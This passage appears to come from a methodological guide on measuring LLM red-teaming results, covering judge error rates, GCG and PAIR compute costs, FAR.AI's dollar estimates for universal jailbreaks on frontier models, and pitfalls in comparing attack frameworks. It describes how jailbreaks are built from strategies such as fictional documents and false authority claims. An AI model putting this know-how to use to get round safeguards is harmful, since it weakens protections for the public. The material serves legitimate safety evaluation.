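A judge's published precision can be misleading when attacks on the target rarely succeed. PyRIT's direct judge has a precision of 89% on a labelled set in which nearly half the responses are real successes. Its figures imply a false positive rate of about 8%. If its false positive and false negative rates stayed the same on a target with a true success rate of 2%, the judge's precision would fall to about 15%.

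The judge's error rates may change when the target is hardened. A hardened target often refuses outright, and a plain refusal is easier to judge than a half-compliant answer, so the false positive rate (FPR) may fall. A defence that makes the target produce garbled text or vague, evasive replies could raise it. Finding out requires checking the judge on responses from that target.

A reported rate of zero isn't reliable either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. Without human labels, the correction can't help with such a batch, because there are no reported failures to scale up. If a judge detected one in five real successes and reported none in 100 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%.

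### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much these problems matter in practice by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the judge. They ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, GCG and a method that disables the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. Both attacks used the 520 requests in AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests that many of the reviewed papers reuse, which gave 2,080 responses in total. The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses without seeing any judge's verdict and found 48 successes (4.6%).

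The table gives the results for GCG. The last column follows from the counts of missed and false successes.

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Missed, of 48 | False successes | False share of counted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 18% |
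| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 78% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 37% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 17% |

No judge had a false positive rate above 5%, but between 17% and 78% of the attacks counted as successful had actually failed, depending on the judge. The judge with the 1–5 scale matched the human success rate of 4.6% only because its 16 misses and 16 false successes cancelled out.

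The HarmBench classifier rates Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, OpenAI Moderation ranks them the other way round, and the human labels show no clear difference. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had judged unsuccessful attacks, most of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the gap between the models under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Such a reversal is a real risk but not the usual outcome, since the other six judges scored the two models within one point of each other.

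The cutoff for success also matters. With the 1–5 scale, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, but counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The cutoff hardly affected the ASR from the 0–10 judge, whose scores clustered at the two ends of the scale.

Large differences between attacks appeared with every judge. With all eight, disabling refusals succeeded more often than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge and model.

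One person wrote the criterion after a pilot round and assigned the human labels, so Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one reference point, not as the truth. They also note that annotators can only judge what they know. A programmer can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A different annotator would change the counts of missed and false successes, but not the disagreement between the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation, which doesn't depend on the human labels.

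### Garak's detectors against an LLM judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a complete framework, garak version 0.13.2. In that version, 82% of the built-in detectors used fixed rules such as keyword lists. They sent up to 100 prompts from each of 25 attack categories to Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with the temperature at zero. They ran the test three times on each model and collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs.

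Two judges scored every pair: garak's default detector and the LLM Grok-4.1, which had a general description of what counts as success. A category counted as unstable if their verdicts differed on more than 5% of its responses, and 22 of the 25 categories were unstable. In six categories, the judges disagreed more often than they agreed. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading.

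Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, so Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the responses in the unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Measured against GPT-5.2's verdicts, Garak's detectors were 72% accurate and the LLM judge, Grok-4.1, was 89% accurate.

The average hides large differences between categories.

| Category | Garak's detector | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
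| Misleading | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | 21% | 95% |
| Topic | 51% | 60% |
| TAP | 82% | 75% |
| Leak Replay | 88% | 79% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that garak's Misleading detector and the verifier defined success differently. In Topic, neither judge agreed with the verifier much more than half the time. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both judges do badly, the attack may have no clear criterion for success. Fixed rules did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including TAP and Leak Replay. Accuracy was highest, at 89.9%, when Erez and colleagues replaced only 17 of the detectors.

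They also report that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points depending on the judge. This figure is a range of uncertainty, not an observed change in score. They calculated the range by adding the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and the verifier disagreed to the score, and subtracting it from the score. The score would move by the full amount only if every disagreement went the same way, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel.

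All the accuracy figures depend on labels from GPT-5.2. To check them, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. GPT-5.2 counted ten failures as successes and missed four successes. If GPT-5.2 mislabels 7% of all responses, each accuracy figure could be off by at most seven points, and Grok-4.1 would still lead by at least 82% to 79%. But a sample of 200 can't rule out an error rate of 11%, which could in theory reverse the order. The check is also weak evidence about any single category, because 200 labels across 25 categories is only eight for each. Seven of the ten false successes were in two categories, Encoding and ANSI Escape.

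The study shows that garak's scores depended heavily on its detectors, a finding that requires no reference labels. The size of the improvement is less certain. Frameworks also come with different default judges, so comparing their built-in scores partly compares the judges.

### Panels and verifiers

A common remedy is to have several judges vote. Erez and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Grok-4.1. The majority agreed with the verifier 88.1% of the time, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone at 89.3%. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

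*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives evidence that judges share mistakes. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila in Montreal collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, counting unmodified requests as one. When all the other judges got a response wrong, the remaining judge was right only about 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

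The title refers to judges doing little better than chance, a finding that holds for a particular group of difficult responses. To save labour, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. People agreed with StrongREJECT on 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses). The researchers then balanced the sample so that half the responses were truly harmful. This procedure removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for one model and 58% for another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 82% and 90% for the same classifier on other samples, drawn from models with and without defences. The low figures therefore apply to difficult cases rather than to judges in general. Those cases determine the score on a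 hardened target, where most of the counted successes may be borderline.

A verifier such as GPT-5.2 is another LLM judge that makes errors, and it may make the same ones as the judge it checks. It is more useful for finding responses that a person should read. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted ten. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes, so a person could have checked most of the successes by reading about a tenth of the responses. Testers should also sample some responses on which the judges agree, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes unanimously wrong.

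### Human labels for each target and technique

Human labels supply the TPR and FPR that the correction formula needs. The number of labels a tester needs depends on the precision required. In one example, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than ten percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a 40% success rate from a 65% one, but not to measure a 2% one.

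For the hardened target above, with an FPR of 0.05, labelling 200 real failures would leave the estimated success rate uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction, even with unlimited test responses. Reducing this to one point would take about 2,400 labels. Having a person read every response that the judge counted as a success would take much less work. In 1,000 responses, the judge would count 67 as successes, and reading them would remove all 49 false ones. A smaller sample of the rejected responses would then show whether the judge was missing many successes.

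Some frameworks now publish their judges' error rates. PyRIT stores separate results for each combination of model, instructions and temperature, and prints them beside the attack results when they exist. PyRIT's results show that a judge's quality depends on the kind of harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's severity scores differed from human ones by an average of 0.16 for violence and 0.34 for software exploits. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes similar tests, with labels from both people and LLMs, but not every detector has a result. According to garak's *Reporting* page, the confidence intervals it prints account for detector errors where the error rates are available and otherwise are calculated as if the detector were perfect.

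These published rates are averages over a fixed set of responses, and a judge's errors can change with the target. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often labeled harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method.

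In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used LLM judges to grade two models' answers to exam questions and corrected both models' scores with the same judge error rates. In biology, this gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The correction divides by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so when that difference is small, a slight mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result.

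The data from Wan and colleagues show the same effect for attacks. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 real successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3. Its combined TPR for the two models is 56% and its combined FPR is 0.6%. Correcting the raw scores of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3 with these combined rates gives 6.9% and 2.4%. The human rates are 4.2% and 5.0%, so the raw scores wrongly make Llama 2 look more vulnerable, and the correction widens that false gap. Correcting each score with that model's own error rates would have removed it.

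Judges' error rates also differ between attack techniques. Attacks that add strings of meaningless characters can produce incoherent replies, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that judges may count these as successes more often. Techniques that use a judge's score to choose or improve their attacks can also end up selecting for the judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, may sample thousands of responses and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack.

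## Measuring the cost of a successful attack

Two models can have the same attack success rate (ASR) even if one is much harder to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. In a test that allows ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second model took ten times as much effort to break.

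In computer security, a system's work factor is the amount of computation an attacker needs to breach it. Attackers can break most ciphers by trying every key, so security depends in practice on whether they have enough computing power to do so. Effort also matters when comparing attack frameworks, because a tester with a fixed budget wants to know which technique finds the most flaws for the money. A low success rate is also stronger evidence of robustness if the attack was expensive.

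### The computation in one attempt

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens. Computing gradients, as GCG does, adds about $4NL$ more.

They compared three attacks. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random. Each attempt runs the target once and the judge once, so it costs

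$$c_{\text{JailBroken}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

Here $N_M$ and $N_J$ are the sizes of the target and the judge, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the reply, and $L_J$ is the length of the text that the judge reads. PAIR uses the same compute plus that of its attacker model. GCG adds a 20-token string to the request and improves it step by step. Each step computes gradients once and tries 128 candidate strings, which adds $(128+3)\times 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}$, where $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the combined length of the request and the string, and the 3 accounts for the gradients.

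The table shows this calculation for a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each, using lengths near the middle of the paper's ranges. One TFLOP is a trillion operations.

| Part of the attempt | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target's reply (250 tokens) | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge (2,000 tokens) | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| GCG's search (100 tokens) | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 210 |

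A template attempt uses 36 TFLOPs and a GCG step uses 246, nearly seven times as much. Anyone who counts only attempts treats the two as equal. The judge accounts for most of the template attempt's compute, and an attacker who reads the replies wouldn't need it.

### Risk-compute curves

Each attack runs on a goal until it succeeds or has used ten attempts. For each limit K on the number of attempts, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate the share of goals reached (an any-of-K rate) and the average compute used per goal. The risk-compute curve plots the share of goals reached against the average compute. A steep rise near the left edge means that the attack succeeds with little compute.

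Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute at the first tested limit where the attack has reached at least half the goals, or infinity if it never does. Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the compute at its right-hand end. This formula gives the curve's average height, which has no unit, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, which requires dividing by compute again. They are best read as the risk an attacker gains per unit of compute.

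The table shows the results for Tulu3-RLVR, a version of the open 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3. This version has completed the last stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The test used 200 HarmBench goals and ten random seeds.

| | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| ASR over goals, up to ten attempts | 90% | 79% | 54% |
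| Average efficiency (10⁻³ risk per TFLOP) | 18.9 | 6.7 | 1.0 |

PAIR needed 2.8 times as much compute as the templates to reach half the goals, and GCG needed almost 20 times as much. A reader could not infer a gap that large from the success rates of 90% and 54%. All three attacks reached 100% of the goals on the base version of the same model, which had no safety training, but GCG still needed 6.4 times as much compute as the templates to reach half of them.

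These figures are averages over all goals, including those where the attack failed. The compute per successful attack is therefore higher, by up to a factor of two at a 50% success rate.

The totals are also lower than the formulas imply. With the lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, a single template attempt on this model should take at least 32 TFLOPs, more than the 25.7 they give for reaching half the goals. The comparison between attacks is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the factor of 6.4 on the base model is close to the 6.8 that the formulas give for one attempt.

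GCG also ran for only ten steps here, versus 500 in the comparison with Generation Exploitation described earlier, so its 54% may rise with more steps.

Average efficiency is useful when an attack never reaches half the goals. On an earlier version of Tulu 3, PAIR and GCG both have infinite compute to 50% risk, but PAIR's efficiency is seven times GCG's. The full curve can also show what neither summary does. Under PAIR, extra safety training makes a Qwen3 model easier to break at low budgets and harder at high ones, so the curves with and without the training cross.

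### What a compute count leaves out

Compute can rise for reasons that have little to do with resistance. GCG's compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. But the attacker has to run the target to compute gradients, and by the formulas each GCG step takes about five times as much compute on the larger model. The remaining factor of about four comes from additional steps. For the template attacks, compute rose only 2.8-fold, and the ASR fell only from 99% to 94%.

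The count leaves out human labour. JailBroken's count is low partly because people had already written its eight templates, whereas GCG builds its string from scratch and uses compute for the whole search. Users of a framework that ships with good templates benefit from that earlier work without repeating it, at least until developers train their models against those templates.

Access matters too, because an attacker without the target's weights can run GCG only on a substitute model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on Qwen2.5-0.5B and used them against Qwen3-8B. The strings succeeded on 15% of goals, and the success rate levelled off early, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

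FLOPs also leave out memory limits, waiting time, account bans and the provider's price. A run of 200 goals on one GPU took roughly half an hour to an hour with JailBroken or PAIR, and three to ten hours with GCG. Every success also counts the same, whether the reply is merely rude or contains a working exploit.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Attackers of a commercial model pay by the token, so dollars are a more natural unit for them than FLOPs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak in each of four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They did the work in June and July 2026 for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

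Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional document with a gap to fill. Another 21 support the request, for example with a false claim of authority. The rest are 17 transformations, such as encodings, and six fixed follow-up messages. The blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both sets are spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. All the attacks are static, because methods that search against the live target would have been too expensive to run on so many combinations.

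The 360 attack goals are split evenly across five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are harmful in themselves, and half state a harmful intent openly. As a baseline, Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times. At least one reply succeeded for 15 goals on Grok, one each on Gemini and GPT, and none on Claude, so nearly all of the success reported below is due to the attacks.

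Testing every combination on every goal and model would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues used three stages instead and applied them separately to each model and domain.

| Stage | Goals in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that passes the third stage counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, explains the focus on single domains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* People who write ransomware usually don't build bombs, so a jailbreak that works in only one domain can still do a lot of harm.

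| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spend per jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be due to chance. The 95% intervals for the random search are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

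The judge makes these counts conservative. It consists of three checks by GPT-5.4-mini: whether the reply complies, whether it is relevant to the goal, and whether it contains enough of the harmful details on a list written for that goal. Against human labels for 600 responses, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates held for every combination, a combination would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average, since $(0.75-0.023)/(0.764-0.023)\approx 0.98$.

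This matters most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge missed a third of the real successes there. At that rate, even a combination that succeeded on all 72 goals would score only about 67% on average and fail the test. The misses can't be that uniform, because ten expert combinations did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. There is also separate evidence that defences are stronger in this domain. On Gemini, for example, the provider's interface blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests before the model produced anything, and almost none in the other four domains.

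### From average spend to the cost of one jailbreak

The $58 is the total spent on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks found, which implies a total of about $3,700. For Gemini, the same calculation gives about $5,000. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations in random order. This attacker first screens each one on eight goals. If it succeeds on at least four, the attacker tests it on 103 goals in total, enough to distinguish reliably between a true success rate of 85% and one of 75%. The expected cost is

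$$\text{cost}=\bar c\times\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times r$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, $\bar s$ is the share of combinations that pass the screen, $|V|$ is the number of combinations, and $w_v$ is the probability that combination $v$ passes both tests. The fraction is therefore the average number of combinations the attacker has to try. The last factor, $r$, corrects for near-duplicates. If one combination in ten passes the screen, screening cuts the average number of attempts per combination from 103 to 17.5, which saves a lot of money.

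Excluding biology, the result ranges from $102 in the chemical domain to $206 in cyber for Grok, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the screen, the costs rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also varied the size of the screen, the 75% threshold and other settings. These changes moved the dollar amounts by up to about a factor of ten but never changed the order of the models.

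FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber on Grok, where the second estimate is $206. The lower figure is presumably the average spend per jailbreak in that domain. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a cost comparison between frameworks is valid only if both costs are of the same kind. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested. The technical results don't support that, since a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

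### The correction for near-duplicates

Ten jailbreaks that work on a model may be ten different ideas or ten versions of one. Timm and colleagues treat a model as more exposed, and therefore easier to break, when the ideas are different. They measure the overlap between two combinations of building blocks as the number of blocks they share divided by the number of distinct blocks across both, ignoring any block that every combination contains. For example, two combinations of four blocks each that share two have an overlap of 2/6, or one third.

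With $\rho_{uv}$ as the overlap between combinations $u$ and $v$, and 1 as the overlap of a combination with itself, the correction is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{u,v} w_u\,\rho_{uv}\,w_v}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

For $n$ equally good jailbreaks that all overlap by the same amount $\rho$, the factor becomes $1+(n-1)\rho$. With ten jailbreaks that have nothing in common, the factor is 1 and the cost is unchanged. With an overlap of one third, the factor is 4. If all ten are identical, the factor is 10, and the model counts as having a single jailbreak.

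This correction doesn't fit the attacker it is meant to describe. Someone who tries 1,000 combinations in random order, ten of which work, will find the first working one after about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity still matters, because a developer could probably block ten versions of one idea with a single fix, and because ten versions give less evidence than ten separate ideas of how common jailbreaks are outside this set. The corrected figure is better understood as a score for how exposed a model is than as a forecast of what an attacker would pay.

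### What zero successes can show

The search found nothing on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and dividing by zero gives no cost at all. But zero successes in many attempts do limit how common successes can be. If each random combination is a universal jailbreak with probability $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

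$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n=1{,}000$, the rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At 0.3%, an attacker would have to try 334 combinations on average to find a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues convert this limit into a cost of more than $14,200.

This is a lower bound on the average amount an attacker would have to spend, if a universal jailbreak exists. They describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, which is too strong because some attackers get lucky. At a rate of 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would find a jailbreak within their first 100 combinations.

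The dollar amount is also less precise than the bound on the rate. It is $14,200 for all four models wherever the search found nothing, although their providers charge different prices. It also stays the same when the attacker skips the screen, which should make the search much more expensive according to the formula. One explanation is that the $14,200 includes the full 103-goal test for every combination. If so, it should be compared with the unscreened costs for Grok, which gives a gap of at least 15- to 20-fold. The announcement's figure of more than a hundredfold comes from comparing the $14,200 with the $58 average. The true gap could be that large or larger, since $14,200 is only a lower limit, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is.

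The rule of three applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. A thousand combinations of 67 blocks still contain only 23 core strategies, so testing them gives little evidence about a 24th. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave expects anyone who puts in enough effort can still find one for every model.

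The judge also adds some uncertainty. The human labels included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, close relatives of the two strongest models, and none was a real success. The judge's false positive rate on such models is low, but without any real successes in the sample, nobody could measure how many it would miss.

### Random search and expert search

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's success rate per combination was therefore 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times the random rate on Gemini.

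Much of this came from knowing which blocks to leave out. The five blocks the expert used far more often than chance all raised the success rate in the random sample. Several blocks the expert avoided lowered it or made no difference. Gleave adds that experts combine different kinds of trick, whereas a random draw often repeats the same kind. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains.

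Both searches nevertheless found the same weak points. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of the two sets in each of the five domains on Grok and Gemini. The rank correlation across these ten domain-model pairs was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both searches ranked the pairs identically. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search already exposes but did not find new kinds of weakness.

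This is encouraging for cheap automated tools, but ten pairs are thin evidence. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.7 to 0.98, and they are not independent, because they come from only two models and the same five domains. A domain that is well defended on both models, as biology seems to be, raises the correlation by itself. Above all, the expert had to choose from the same 67 blocks as the random search, which left little chance to discover a new kind of weakness. The result supports using random search to rank a model's weak spots, but it doesn't show that random search finds everything an unrestricted expert would find.

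Combinations that succeeded about half the time or more on the weaker models never succeeded on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.6% of combinations chosen this way would be universal on those two models, although the rule is only approximate here because one person picked the set by hand.

### What the dollar figures leave out

Tokens are only part of an attacker's costs. FAR.AI's estimates assume that the attacker already has its tools, building blocks and lists of goals. They also leave out the red-teamer's time, so the study doesn't give the full cost of the expert search. The time skilled people need to break a model is a separate measurement.

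Account bans could make an attack much more expensive, but Gleave considers them currently weak because banned users can buy new accounts from resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit, for example $500, which users would lose if the provider banned them before they had spent it. A single ban would then cost almost nine times as much as the average jailbreak for Grok. FAR.AI's tests don't include any such obstacle, so breaking a model could cost much more in practice than in the tests.

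Cost also has to be weighed against what the attacker gets. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws. Price reflects at most the ease of deployment, so a $58 jailbreak that yields textbook chemistry may matter less than a $5,000 one that yields a working weapon design.

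FAR.AI plans to add new models to the leaderboard as companies release them, and later to add a section for open-weight models. Its team has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. The July figures already cover an older generation of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models up to November 2026, puts the chance of breaking the chemical safeguards in one attempt at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those rates can't be converted into a dollar cost without the price of an attempt and the success rate on each goal.

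## Setting up a fair comparison between frameworks

Two frameworks can attack the same target on the same budget and still produce success rates that aren't comparable, because one may contain a software fault, use a stronger attacker model or come with an easier list of goals. To find out which framework has the better techniques, a tester has to eliminate these differences and then run enough attempts to distinguish a real gap in success rates from chance.

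### Faults in the software

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox of twelve attacks and lists faults its developers found in existing software. Several concern the chat template, the fixed text added around each message to mark whose turn it is. Some model files come with a template that differs from the model developer's own, or with the wrong marker for the end of a turn. A framework that uses these files attacks a slightly different system from the one people use. Some templates also insert the current date, so the same test sends a different input when it is run on a later date.

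GCG searches over tokens, but someone attacking a hosted model can send only text, which the provider's software splits into tokens again. The new tokens may not match the original ones. For example, if a request ends in "garden" and the attack string begins with "ing", the software may split "gardening" differently, and the model then never receives the sequence that GCG found.

Older toolboxes check whether the attack string's tokens stay the same when converted to text and back, but they convert only that string. This misses changes where the string joins the request or the template, so AdversariaLLM converts the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, the fuller check ruled out 2% more candidates and affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to how text is split into tokens, it raised the attack success rate by up to 28% on some models, with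 the same weights, goals and algorithm. A framework without these corrections would therefore look weaker than one with them, even if both ran the same attack.

Processing several prompts at once can also change a model's replies, even when the model always chooses the most probable token. With standard software, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies matched those it gave when it received the prompts one at a time. AdversariaLLM's code raised this to 71%. Many of the changed replies may still get the same verdict, so the success rate probably changes less than the replies do.

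A simple check is to send a few plain requests through both frameworks and compare the exact input that reaches the model. If the inputs differ, the success rates will partly reflect how each framework prepares its input, as well as the attacks.

### The attacker model

When an LLM writes a framework's attacks, the choice of that LLM can matter as much as the technique. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had eight attacker models write questions about 500 short passages. An attack succeeded if the target's answer contradicted the passage or added invented facts, so the test measures unfaithful answers, not jailbreaks. Each attacker wrote three kinds of question per passage, for a total of 1,500 attempts against each target. The table gives the success rates for four of the attackers, with 95% intervals.

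| Attacker model | Against Llama-3.1-8B | Against Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% (1.8–3.4) | 1.7% (1.1–2.5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.2% (3.3–5.3) | 2.9% (2.2–3.9) |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.7% (5.5–8.0) | 7.3% (6.1–8.8) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.3% (8.8–11.9) | 13.0% (11.4–14.8) |

Against Llama-3.1-8B, changing the attacker changed the success rate by a factor of four. Changing the kind of question changed it by a factor of two, from 3.9% for hard comprehension questions to 7.6% for questions with a false premise. Part of the difference between these factors arises because there were eight attackers but only three kinds of question. If two frameworks had used the same technique with different attackers, a reader could easily have credited one of them with a better technique.

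The ranking of the attackers is less certain than the size of the effect. Three LLM judges voted on each answer, and their majority verdicts agreed poorly with GPT-4o's on which answers were unfaithful (the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.325). Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, came first, possibly because it wrote muddled questions that no answer could fit.

The pattern is clearer for jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based attack. They first trained the attackers to stop refusing, so that refusals would not lower their success rates. An attacker's average success then rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell steeply once the target's score passed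 the attacker's. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning.

If this pattern still holds, a framework that keeps the same default attacker for a year will show falling success rates as newer targets arrive, and its users may mistake an outdated attacker for better safeguards. A tester who wants to compare techniques should give both frameworks the same attacker model. A buyer may care more about how the tools perform as delivered, which the tester should measure by running them again with their default attackers. A report should include both results because they measure different things.

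### The attack goals

Frameworks usually come with their own attack goals, some of which are hardly harmful. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, discussed in the section on counting attempts, include ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten under "political activities" with OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying with only one would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks get around an explicit ban.

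The "adult content" category has the same problem. One of its requests is to explain how the subscription model of adult websites works. In this and some other categories, requests succeeded up to 80% to 94% of the time without any jailbreak.

Mild goals raise every framework's success rate and hide differences between frameworks. Suppose one framework achieves 30% of the harmful goals and another achieves 15%. If half the goals on the list are mild requests that the target answers anyway, the reported rates are 65% and 57.5%. The first framework succeeds twice as often on the goals that matter, but its reported rate is only 7.5 percentage points higher.

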